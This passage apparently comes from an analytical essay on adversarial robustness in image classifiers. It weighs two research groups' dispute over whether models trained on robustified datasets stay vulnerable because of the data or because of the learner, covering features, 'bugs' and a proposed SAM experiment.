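where σᵢ is the variance in direction i, d is the number of directions and C sets how heavily the attacker pays for large ℓ2 changes. With C = 4 and two directions of variance 1, the extra loss is 1.56. If the variances are 1.5 and 0.5, it is 3.44, although the total variance is the same. For this one learner and this one kind of attacker, vulnerability really is a property of the data. It is lowest when the data vary equally in all directions, as the ℓ2 norm treats all directions equally.

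### The dispute over the robustness gap

Li and colleagues infer from M_R's poor robustness that data are not "the only source of adversarial vulnerability". If robust features alone don't make a model robust, they argue, the model must have weaknesses of its own. They suggest combining adversarial training across several learning methods.

Crawford and colleagues reject the inference because it assumes that D_R leaves only robust features to learn. If M_R uses non-robust features, its failure is no evidence about a model that uses only robust ones. They attribute the gap to "naive attempts to distill [robust features] into a dataset".

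The objection is sound, but Li and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on that inference. When models were trained on the same robustified images, their robustness varied with two aspects of the learner, the learning method and, in supervised training, the augmentations.

Crawford and colleagues also seem to contradict themselves. In their introduction, they write that robust datasets "still contain non-robust features", which makes features part of the data. Later they write that features are "not uniquely defined by the task (i.e. dataset)" but by how the input is processed. If processing defines the features, it is hard to see how a dataset could contain any before a network processes it.

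The two statements are compatible if "feature" has a different sense in each. Formally, a feature is any function of the input, and whether it correlates with the label is a property of the data. D_R contains a non-robust feature in this sense if some fragile function predicts its labels, whether or not any network computes that function. A network's architecture and training determine which of the many predictive functions it computes.

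On this reading, the statement that D_R contains non-robust features means only that they are available, which is almost trivial because Goh's mixtures of a robust feature and noise exist in any dataset with a robust feature. The interesting finding is that a ResNet-50 with standard training picks up such features from D_R. The evidence from JS_Δ concerns this finding directly, since it comes from networks of this kind. Re-emergence therefore also depends on both the dataset and the learner, since another learner might use different features of the same images.

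It also brings the two groups' positions closer than their papers suggest. How a network processes its input depends on the learner, so Crawford and colleagues also place part of the cause outside the data. But they deny that a model using robust features would have a further, undefended weakness. That denial is too strong at 5/255, where, by their own measurements, probable bugs account for about 19 points of the robustness gap.

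Training on D_R with SAM would directly test whether undefended bugs explain much of the gap, since SAM seems to remove bugs and leave features unchanged. If so, robust accuracy at 5/255 should rise by roughly those 19 points. A much smaller gain seems more likely, because on the original images the attacker mostly switched to features when SAM had removed bugs.
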